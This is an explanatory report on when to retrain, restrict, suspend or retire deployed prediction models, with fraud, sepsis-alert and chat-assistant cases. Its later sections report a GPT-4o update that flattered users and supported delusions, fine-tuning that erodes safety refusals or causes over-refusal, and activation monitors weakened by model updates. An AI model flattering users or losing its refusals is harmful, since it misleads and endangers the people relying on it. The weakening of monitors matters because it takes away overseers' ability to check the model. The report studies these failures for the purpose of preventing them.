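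Another remedy is a holdout set, a random part of the population for whom the operator doesn't use the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout set would receive the usual care without a score, and the hospital would train the next model on their outcomes. The hospital can't simply train on women who had a score but no treatment, because the score helped decide who went untreated.

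Some of the held-out women who need aspirin won't get it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives can be worse because a biased score affects everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from a well-chosen holdout set grows with the two-thirds power of the population. A population eight times as large has only about four times the total harm, so the harm per person halves. They assume, among other things, that a more accurate score helps patients more and that prediction error shrinks steadily with more data. A hospital where doctors ignore the score would gain much less.

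If the bank exempted a random 1% of payments from the fraud model, it would lose about $70 more a day. After 90 days, the exempted payments would include only about 45 frauds, which is too few to train a new model but might be enough to reveal a large bias in the existing data. Exempting more payments would provide more data but increase the losses.

If a hospital won't withhold alerts at random, it can compare patients who score just above the threshold for treatment with those who score just below it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change during the study. The comparison provides the most information about patients near the threshold and little about those at very high risk.

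### Faulty, unfinished and scarce data

At the music-streaming service with the failed data join, retraining could make a temporary fault permanent. Suppose that 500 subscribers really have stopped listening and 40% of them will leave. The failed join makes another 2,000 subscribers look equally inactive, but only 5% of those will leave. The training data now contain 300 departures among 2,500 apparently inactive subscribers, so the new model predicts a 12% risk for anyone who looks inactive. After engineers repair the join, only the subscribers who really have stopped listening will look inactive, and the model will still predict a 12% risk for them when their true risk is 40%.

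A test on other records from the faulty period wouldn't reveal this, because they contain the same error. The service should also test the candidate on records from before the fault, or on a sample that engineers have checked by hand.

Recent data can be wrong because some outcomes aren't known yet. If the bank takes 30 days to learn of a fraud and trains on the last 90 days of payments, about a third of the frauds will be labelled "honest". These are the newest frauds, and they include the methods the bank most wants the model to recognise. The bank should leave out the last 30 days or mark those outcomes as unknown.

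Even when the data are sound, there may be too little to retrain on. Davis, Walsh and Matheny warn that retraining on recent patients discards what the existing model has learned, can fit chance patterns in the new data, and may do no better than recalibration. These risks are greatest when small hospitals retrain complex models.

Suppose a hospital has data on 1,000 recent patients, 30 of whom had the outcome. It can estimate the overall odds to within a factor of about 1.4, which is enough to correct predictions that are too high or too low overall. But a full refit would have to estimate 76 weights with only 30 cases, and the resulting model might fit those 1,000 patients very well and predict badly for the next 1,000.

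### Regressions behind a better average

Suppose the bank's new model catches 39 frauds a day instead of 35. It might catch ten that the old model missed but miss six that the old one caught, which are called regressions. To find them, the bank has to run both models on the same payments and count the gains and losses separately. In a week with 70 gains and 42 losses, the net improvement of 28 is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. But the bank should still look at the 42 losses, because if most of them involve one type of merchant, fraudsters can exploit that weakness.

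Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, found a large regression after a common kind of update, in which a model gains a data source that only some patients have. They used data from 78,475 emergency department visits to predict, three hours after arrival, which patients would be admitted to hospital. The original model used vital signs and basic information from arrival. They retrained it once on the same inputs and once with laboratory results added.

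The laboratory results raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.802. A list of the 20% of visits with the highest risk caught 38.4% of all admitted patients, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But the new list caught only 4.2% of admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. In a typical test set, that was about 38 of 889 patients instead of 167.

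Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so the model treated a lack of tests as a sign of low risk. The model also drew on laboratory results for some of the information it had previously taken from age, so its weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. This weakened a useful predictor for patients who had no laboratory results to replace it.

A calibration check wouldn't have caught the problem, because the update with laboratory results was closer than ordinary retraining to the actual admission rate for visits without those results. That rate was 22.7%, while the update predicted 26.7% on average and ordinary retraining predicted 33.9%. The untested patients lost their places because patients with results moved ahead of them.

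The result held at a second hospital, where Siddappa and colleagues wrote down their predictions before training any models. The list there included 4.9% of admitted patients without results, compared with 22.6% after ordinary retraining. The result also held for a different type of model, based on decision trees.

Changes to the model itself recovered only part of the loss at the first hospital. Keeping the old score for untested patients raised the share of those later admitted whom the list caught to 13.9%. Training the new model to preserve the old one's correct rankings raised it to 11.3%. Reserving the same share of the list for untested patients as they had before brought it back to 18.7%, and the list still caught 38.1% of all admitted patients. But with this fix, the list caught 11.7% of untested Black patients who were later admitted, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining,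 so the fix needed its own subgroup check.

These tests used past records, so they don't show that anyone would have been harmed. For each untested patient the update stopped flagging, it flagged about three more patients who had been tested, a trade a hospital could reasonably accept. But the tested patients already had some medical attention. Siddappa and colleagues suggest that an early alert may matter most for people doctors haven't yet fully examined, though they say this needs its own study.

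### Small losses that add up

A bank may accept a slightly less accurate model because it is faster or cheaper to run. Suppose it approves a monthly update whenever the new model's catch rate is no more than two percentage points below the current model's. If each new model is one point worse than the last, every update passes, and after twelve updates the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 68%.

Statisticians call this bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may have to show only that it isn't much worse than the previous one. Jean Feng and colleagues have studied the same problem in repeatedly updated medical software.

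The bank can prevent losses from building up across updates by comparing each candidate with the original model as well as the incumbent. If it allows a total loss of three points from the original, the fourth update fails. That comparison isn't enough if fraud patterns have changed, because the original may have got worse too. A candidate that catches 68% of today's frauds looks good beside an original that now catches 65%, so the bank also needs a fixed minimum, such as 75%.

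Testing many candidates creates a similar risk, because a bad one can pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad candidates and the bank tries 20 bad ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The bank should therefore test the winner again on cases not used to choose it.

### Retraining that restores only part of the loss

A retrained model can be better than the deployed one and still not be good enough for the job. One reason is that its training data may mostly describe the old conditions. In the retail example, a price cut used to multiply demand by 2.5 and now multiplies it by 1.6. If the change happened three months ago and the company retrains on a year of data, a model that weights every month equally will estimate about 2.3, only a quarter of the way to the new value. Dropping the older months would fix that but leave much less data. The company should test the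 retrained model only on weeks since the change, because a test on the whole year would overstate its accuracy under current conditions.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that existing procedures for choosing an update pick the one that most improves accuracy, without checking whether the improvement is sufficient. They also found no settled guidance on what to do when no update improves accuracy enough.

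In a system of several models, one can improve while the final result gets worse. Wang and Machida demonstrate this with software for self-driving cars in *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems*. The first model estimates depth from two camera images, and the second uses those estimates to locate other cars. A new version of the first model reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. It was more accurate within 10 metres but less accurate beyond 20, where most of the cars were. The second model's score for locating cars in three dimensions fell from 44.75 to 42.62, even after retraining on the new estimates.

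Wang and Machida found a smaller effect in a system that sorts social media posts by topic. The first model's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.3%, but the whole system's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 92.1%. For posts about crime, the system's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. In both experiments they changed the training method or the type of model, so neither is an example of routine retraining on newer data, but both show why an operator should test the whole system after changing one part.

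Retraining can also work well. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a language-model system that helps an online retailer manage risk. Its developers retrain it whenever its main performance measure falls 5% below its level after the previous update. They report that over 90 days, each round restored performance and then raised it to a new high. However, they had expert labels for new cases, which many operators lack, and they were assessing their own product. They also describe a gradual recovery over about seven days, but the measure is a seven-day rolling figure, so it would climb for a week even if the model had improved overnight.

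### Fine-tuning and lost safety training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. An operator may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as the operator's own customer-service conversations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety training. This is probably because the new training rewards only good customer service. If none of the examples contains a dangerous request, nothing preserves the refusals as the model's parameters change.

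Better customer service scores won't reveal this loss. The operator should test the model before and after fine-tuning with the same dangerous requests, along with harmless requests that resemble them, because a model can also start refusing too much. If the new version answers none of 300 dangerous requests, its true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be about 1%, which would matter with many thousands of users. Refusal tests can also miss other changes in behaviour, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The operator must also revalidate any monitor built for the old model, since Duan found that fine-tuning substantially weakened more than 40% of the monitors tested.

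### The release procedure

An operator can run these checks in order, starting with the cheapest. The delays in the table are rough estimates for the bank, which needs 30 days to confirm frauds and loses $800 for each day a working update is late.

| Stage | What it can miss | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Try recalibration | Poor ranking and errors confined to one group | About a day |
| Freeze the data | Faults already in the frozen copy | A few hours |
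| Test against the incumbent, the original and a fixed minimum | Anything absent from past data, and people's reactions to the new predictions | One or two days |
| Test subgroups | Small groups and groups that nobody thought to define | None if past data suffice, otherwise weeks |
| Shadow run | Effects of acting on the new predictions | Two days for technical faults, 37 for a week of confirmed outcomes |
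| Canary release | Rare harms and slow feedback | Two weeks, or 44 days with confirmed outcomes |
| Prepare a rollback | Harm done before the switch back | None if engineers prepare it alongside the tests |

*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a paper on kidney disease in people with diabetes, recommends escalating from recalibration to partial and then full retraining. The operator first corrects the overall level of the predictions, then their spread, then refits part of the model and finally all of it, stopping at the first change that reaches the required performance on later cases. If the model clearly no longer ranks cases well, as with the unknown diagnosis codes in Boston, the operator can go straight to retraining once it has enough outcomes. Recalibration is still subject to the feedback problem. If treatment has cut a group's risk from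 50% to 10%, recalibrating on those patients will also lower their scores.

Before comparing models, the operator should freeze a copy of the data so that every candidate is tested on the same cases. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, describe a design for this in pharmaceutical sales forecasting. Later corrections to the records create a new version of the data and leave the old one intact. The system also records when each fact became available, so that a test can't use information that forecasters didn't have at the time. A drop in performance can trigger the evaluation of a new model but isn't grounds for releasing it. Kazemzadeh and Naderi haven't tested the design in real use.

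Even a careful test on past data can't show what will happen when people act on different predictions, and a successful trial of the old model isn't enough to show it either. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) tries to estimate the effect of a new alerting model from a trial of an earlier one. In a simulated trial, the earlier model flagged 28.1% of people, and two new versions flagged 80.2% and 45.6%. The method could only give a range for each new version's effect, largely because the trial provided no evidence of how alerts would affect the additional people flagged.

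In a shadow run, the retrained model scores live payments, but only the current model can stop them. Within a day or two, engineers can see whether inputs are missing, responses are slow or the retrained model would stop far too many payments. Comparing catch rates takes the full 37 days, so the bank may do better to measure accuracy on past data and use the shadow run only to find technical faults.

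A canary release lets the candidate make real decisions for a small share of customers. If it handled 5% of payments, the bank would see about 35 frauds in two weeks. Once those frauds were reported, the bank could detect a fall in the catch rate from 78% to 40%, but not a drop of a few points, because the standard error is about seven points. Some faults show up much sooner. If the candidate stopped 5% of honest payments, about 25 of its 500 payments on the first day would fail, and customers would complain.

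A canary limits the damage from a faulty release, but it also delays the benefit for the other 95% of payments. A two-week canary would cost the bank about $10,600. If a release has a 12% chance of being faulty and the canary cuts the cost of a fault from $100,000 to $5,000, the expected saving is $11,400, slightly more than the delay costs, assuming the canary catches every fault. Waiting 44 days for confirmed frauds would cost about $33,000, far more than it would save. This fits the earlier finding that these stages can lose money when retraining is cheap. In a hospital, where a faulty release could kill someone, a much longer trial may be worthwhile.

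The delays also add up. Waiting for confirmed frauds in both the shadow run and the canary release would take the bank more than 80 days. By then, a 90-day decline would be nearly over, and the newest outcomes in the candidate's training data would be almost four months old.

A rollback has to restore more than the old model file, because the old model may depend on units, category codes and thresholds that engineers changed for the new one. If a hospital brought back a model that reads only the old diagnosis codes but kept sending it the new ones, the rollback would cause a second failure. The operator should store each model with its matching data pipeline, calibration and thresholds, and practise the switch before release. It should also mark every record from the period when the faulty model was in use, so that the outcomes of that model's decisions don't go into the next round of training.

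## When to restrict or withdraw the model

When neither an update nor a rollback restores the model, the bank can limit its use or switch it off. A fallback then has to take over some or all of the fraud detection, so the bank should compare the model's current performance with the fallback's rather than with the model's earlier 80% catch rate.

### Comparing the model with its fallback

Suppose the bank's fallback is a set of simple rules, such as stopping any large payment from a new device. The rules catch 60% of frauds, or 30 of the 50 each day. Compared with the model at its best, keeping the degraded model, which catches 70%, costs $1,000 a day and switching to the rules costs $2,000, so keeping the model is still $1,000 a day cheaper.

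The rules become the better choice if the model's catch rate falls below 60%, and false alarms can also make them better. Suppose each honest payment stopped by mistake costs the bank $10 in staff time and lost business. The rules stop 60 honest payments a day, and the model has begun to stop 200. The extra 140 cost $1,400 a day, but the model saves only $1,000 a day more in fraud than the rules do, so the bank would gain $400 a day by switching to the rules.

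The bank also has to check that the rules catch 60% of frauds. It can run them alongside the model without acting on their results, and count how many confirmed frauds they would have stopped. With a week's 350 frauds, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. It may still be too high, because fraudsters are currently trying to get past the model. Simple rules are easy to work out, so their catch rate could drop once the bank relies on them.

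### When to switch off at once

Suspending a model immediately makes sense when it could do severe or irreversible harm, nobody knows why it is failing, it can't be fixed in time, and a workable fallback exists. The operator can usually turn the model back on the next day, but some of the harm that suspension prevents may be permanent.

When the cause of a decline is unknown, the operator cannot tell how bad it could get. Suppose the bank last confirmed the model's catch rate a month ago, at 70%, and the rate may have fallen to 20% since then. The model would miss 15 frauds a day at 70% and 40 at 20%, while the rules would miss 20. Switching to the rules is better on average if the chance that the rate has fallen to 20% is above one in five. If engineers had traced the decline to one broken input, they could estimate the damage and might rule out the worst case.

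An operator that doesn't control the model may be unable to repair it in time. Davis and colleagues note that drift has already forced hospitals to deactivate proprietary tools. They call for guidance on when a hospital should pause a tool it can't update, and on how to support the people who rely on it during the pause.

Operators can decide beforehand when to stop using a model, so that nobody has to negotiate it during an incident. Yousef and colleagues advise pathology departments to define warning and stop thresholds, and to suspend a model temporarily if safety is at risk. *AEGIS* describes a system for governing medical AI models that change after approval, and tests it on public sepsis data. The system rejects a version of the model if it catches fewer than 65% of sepsis cases. It calls for clinical review if the version catches fewer than 66% of cases or if its specificity is below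 60%.

The one-point gap between review and rejection is too narrow for a test set of 4,067 patients. If 300 of them had sepsis, the standard error of the catch rate would be about 2.8 points. The test set also stays the same between assessments, so it can't reveal a decline caused by a new kind of patient. AEGIS has a separate alarm for changes in the data.

### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

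The best-known suspension of a medical model came in April 2020, when the University of Michigan paused the Epic Sepsis Model. The model is part of Epic's electronic record software. Every 20 minutes, it gives each hospital patient a score, which is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Michigan's inpatient wards used an alert threshold of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6, according to Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

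Wong and colleagues counted these alerts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, and the data ran from November 2019 to late April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined.

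| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

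Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The average hospital went from about 40 alerts a day to 57. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at large hospitals and varied more at small ones.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker. This explains only part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come to about 14% of the smaller number of patients, not 21%. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts.

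The two publications on the episode differ on whether those alerts were wrong, though Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's AI committee, is an author of both. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious. They say the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led the committee to take the model out of use. Wong and colleagues, writing a few months later, did not measure the model's accuracy. They suggest that the share of patients with an alert could have risen simply because patients were sicker, and add that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed many of their responses for bacterial sepsis.

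Many of the alerts may have been right about sepsis but still of little use. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) examined 431,017 admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Of the patients who tested positive for the coronavirus, 28.2% had sepsis associated with the virus. An alert for one of these patients would have been correct, but antibiotics, the standard treatment for bacterial sepsis, don't work against a virus.

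Michigan stopped because nurses reported that the number of alerts, in Singh's words to Piatek, "felt untenable". Raising the threshold instead would have reduced the number of alerts, but if fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis, the remaining alerts might still have flagged the wrong patients.

### What the pause meant for patients

Neither publication reports what happened to Michigan's patients after the pause, or whether the hospital turned the alerts back on. Doctors and nurses were left to watch for sepsis without the software, so any harm to patients from the pause depends on how much the alerts had been helping staff detect sepsis.

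Michigan's own research suggests that the alerts added little. In an earlier evaluation there, the model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis during the rest of their stay, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one case. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases. Doctors may have already suspected many of those. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model couldn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

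Epic disputes this. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*) that organisations using the model in other ways had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* (Healthcare IT News) also mentions a study that linked the early warning system to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

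Other sepsis alerts have been followed by fewer deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts (uncertainty range 9% to 29%). About 14% of the patients in these studies died, so if the alerts caused the difference, they prevented roughly three deaths per 100 patients. They made no clear difference to how many patients needed intensive care. For another model, TREWS, the intensive-care review reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. But clinicians may respond fastest to the patients they have the best chance of saving, which would exaggerate the benefit.

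The hospital lost little by pausing the alerts if Michigan's measurements still held that spring, but some patients could have died as a result if the model had been saving as many lives as Epic describes. The pause was reasonable because nurses were overloaded and staff already knew the fallback, but there is no evidence that it made patients safer.

Not every sepsis model flooded hospitals with alerts during the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found no such surge at the two German hospitals it covered. Before training those models, the researchers had removed inputs that usually appear only after a doctor suspects the illness. A hospital deciding whether to pause its model needs to count its own alerts, because another hospital's experience with different software is a poor guide.

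### Restricting where the model works

An operator can often keep the model for the cases where it does better than the fallback and use the fallback for the rest. Suppose 20 of the bank's 50 daily frauds are purchases from newly opened shops. The model now catches only 10 of those 20, but it catches 25 of the other 30. The fallback rules catch 60% of each kind, or 12 and 18.

| Arrangement | Frauds caught at new shops | Other frauds caught | Total |
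|---|---|---|---|
| Model everywhere | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Rules everywhere | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Rules for new shops, model elsewhere | 12 | 25 | 37 |

Restricting the model saves $400 a day compared with leaving it on everywhere. Before restricting it, the bank would have to confirm the split on later data.

A model may fail at particular sites rather than on particular types of case. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters found Epic's sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A hospital group could switch the model off at those sites and keep it elsewhere. But sepsis is also most common at those sites, so they would need the strongest fallback.

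Software can also apply a restriction case by case. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that marks unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. Staff still have to assess those patients, and a new disease could produce many of them when staff are busiest. The method is also unlikely to help when patients look familiar but the same symptoms now indicate something different.

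Another way to restrict a model is to have it advise a person who makes the decision. This protects people only if that person catches the model's mistakes. Yousef and colleagues describe research in which AI assistance made pathologists more accurate overall, but some dropped a correct diagnosis of invasive cancer that they had made without it. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives a similar example from mammography, where early studies suggested that detection software helped radiologists, but some later analyses found that they performed worse with it.

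An operator can test reviewers by adding cases with deliberately wrong scores to their queue and counting how many they correct. The queue also has to include the kinds of mistakes that reviewers are meant to catch. If the bank's investigators see only the payments that the model has stopped, they can release honest customers' payments, but they will never see the 15 frauds a day that the model lets through.

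### Retiring a model for good

The case for permanent retirement is strongest when repeated updates fail to restore acceptable performance, or when nobody needs the model's output any more. Davis and colleagues recommend that an analytics team or governance body review any model that updating can't restore.

A model that misses its target may still be better than the fallback, but maintenance costs can justify retiring it if the difference is small. Suppose its catch rate settles at 62%, so it catches one more fraud a day than the rules and saves the bank $73,000 a year. If keeping it at that level takes four updates a year at $20,000 each, the bank spends $80,000 and would be better off with the rules, provided both cause the same number of false alarms.

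Recent examples from American hospitals mostly involve tools that were never good enough or that nobody needed. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry after accuracy peaked at about 80%. Whether 80% is too low depends on how much work the tool saves. If a registrar takes 30 minutes to prepare a record by hand and 25 minutes to check a draft, and has to redo the one draft in five that is wrong by hand, the tool increases the average time per record from 30 minutes to 31.

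Bruce's *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (2026) describes health systems that dropped tools because patients ignored them or because Epic's software had made them redundant. The dropped tools include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and fall-prevention cameras at Renown. These cases show that hospitals do retire AI tools, but they offer little evidence about models that once worked well and then declined. A tool can also stop being useful while it remains accurate, and Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that users may notice this before the people who monitor the model.

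The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* advises agencies retiring a model to arrange the transfer of data, record what they learned and tell the people affected. The operator should also keep the old model's predictions for anyone who later studies outcomes from the years it was in use.

### What can go wrong when the model goes off

Staff may have become worse at the job while the model was helping them. The best evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced software to spot possible polyps during colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results of a study by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth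 that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

A centre that switched the software off and expected its doctors to return to 28.4% would therefore have overestimated their performance without it by six percentage points. That estimate is uncertain, with a range from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the season or a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI.

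Some evidence suggests that beginners, by contrast, benefit from using detection software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with such software did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could account for much of the result.

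An operator can have staff work without the model on some days and measure the results. This shows how well they would currently perform if the model were withdrawn, and it keeps them in practice. In a hospital, these trials should start in areas where a second check can catch a missed case.

Fallbacks also fail because nobody has tried them at full scale. If investigators replaced the bank's model and spent two minutes on each payment, checking 10,000 payments a day would take about 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. A bank with ten investigators would have to leave most payments unchecked or make customers wait. Testing the fallback on one ordinary day would reveal the shortage.

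Other systems may depend on the model's output. A bank might use the fraud score to set card limits or decide which calls to answer first. If the score disappears and a program fills the gap with zero, every customer will look safe. Engineers should list every system that reads the score and test each one with the score missing.

Withdrawing one model can also make others less accurate. A mortality model trained while kidney-injury alerts were preventing deaths may underestimate the risk once the alerts stop, so the hospital should recheck the mortality model's calibration.

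### Bringing a model back

Before a suspended model returns to use, the operator should know why it failed. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends finding the precise cause of a decline before changing the model, then repeating every test that the model passed before its first release. If the problem was in the data or the patients and the model was left unchanged, the operator should still test it on recent cases, because a hospital's patients and practices don't go back to what they were in 2019 when a COVID-19 wave ends.

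The model also has to perform better than the fallback does now. Nurses may have become better at spotting sepsis during the pause, or the bank's rules may catch less fraud because fraudsters have learned them. A shadow run measures the performance of both the model and the fallback on the same cases. It also lets a hospital count how many alerts its nurses would receive, since the number of alerts forced the pause at Michigan.

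The standard for restoring a model should be higher than the standard for suspending it. Suppose the bank withdraws the model when its catch rate falls below 60% and restores it as soon as one week's rate is above 60%. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% would pass that test about half the time, and the bank could switch it on and off for months. If the bank instead required 65% over a week with 350 frauds, the same model would pass about 3% of the time.

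A hospital that pauses a model can use data from those months for retraining, much as it would use a holdout set. If the pause happens during an emergency, however, the outcomes may not resemble those that follow. In Piatek's article, Singh warned that researchers should interpret pandemic data with care.

The operator needs to tell users both when it suspends the model and when it brings it back. Davis, Walsh and Matheny cite a surgical risk calculator that shows a banner when it is updated, but they think a model returning from suspension may need a fuller explanation. Nurses who stopped trusting an alert have little reason to trust it again unless someone tells them what went wrong, what has changed and how to report the problem if it recurs. The operator can then restore the model on one ward or for a small share of payments, with the stop threshold still in force and the fallback ready.

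## Language models served to the public

The companies behind chat assistants face the same choices as the bank and the hospitals, but when one of their services gets worse, the model itself often hasn't changed. A language model's weights (its parameters) normally stay fixed after a version is released, but what the user reads also depends on other software. The company writes a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A router sends each request to one of many servers. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling program picks one, partly at random. A fault at any of these points can make the answers worse even if the model is sound. The company can also release a newer version under the same name, so users get different weights without choosing them.

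Sometimes a model gets worse because the world around it changes, even though the service stays the same. A model trained last year lacks this year's tax thresholds. People also find new uses for it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year earlier. A model's tendency to agree with users, which does little harm when they are drafting an email, can do a lot when they are deciding whether to leave a marriage.

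Retraining is rarely the first remedy for these problems. Engineers can often reverse a change to a prompt or a server within a day, and they can give the model current facts through web search. If the fault is in the server software, retraining the model would not fix it.

A language model's quality is also harder to measure than a classifier's. A bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, but most conversations have no later outcome that shows whether the model answered well. Companies rely on test tasks, users' ratings and complaints, and small declines are hard to distinguish from random variation. Suppose a model solves 70% of coding tasks and a new system prompt lowers that to 67%. With 500 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall. The company would need about 1,900 tasks per version for the fall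 to reach two standard errors.

### Seven changes that made a service worse

OpenAI's article covers one harmful change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers six more in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's program for writing software.

| What changed | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days |
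|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update that flattered users | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Faulty choice of tokens in Claude's answers | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 |
| Less thinking by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
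| Claude Code losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code instructed to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

All seven incidents began with a change the company had made, and none with a model left unchanged for too long. This is partly because companies publish accounts of incidents after users complain about a sudden decline, and knowledge that slowly goes out of date doesn't cause one.

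### The flattering GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user even when this makes its answers worse. The version of GPT-4o released in ChatGPT in April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported delusions.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o regularly, and the April release was meant to combine several improvements, not to repair a decline. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April version added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and the other changes had each looked useful alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

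Before its release, the new version did well on the standard tests, though none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released it.

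The A/B test, which was similar to a canary release, failed because it measured the wrong thing. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users who enjoy flattery are likely to approve of a flattering model. The same kind of feedback had helped make the model sycophantic.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night engineers changed the system prompt, a quick fix that only partly reduced the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which removed the cause but took about 24 hours.

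The GPT‑4o update did the damage, and OpenAI soon reversed it. Even so, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If only one in 10,000 had acted on a bad suggestion, that would be 50,000 people. OpenAI gives no count of people harmed. Postponing the release would have done little harm by comparison, since the old version was good enough to go back to.

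OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. It admitted that it had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

### Faults in the servers

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's router began sending 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages sent there too.

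Anthropic stated publicly that a fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (Willison, 2025). That was accurate for most of the month, but about 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted. A fault that affects few requests can still affect many users if they each send a lot of requests.

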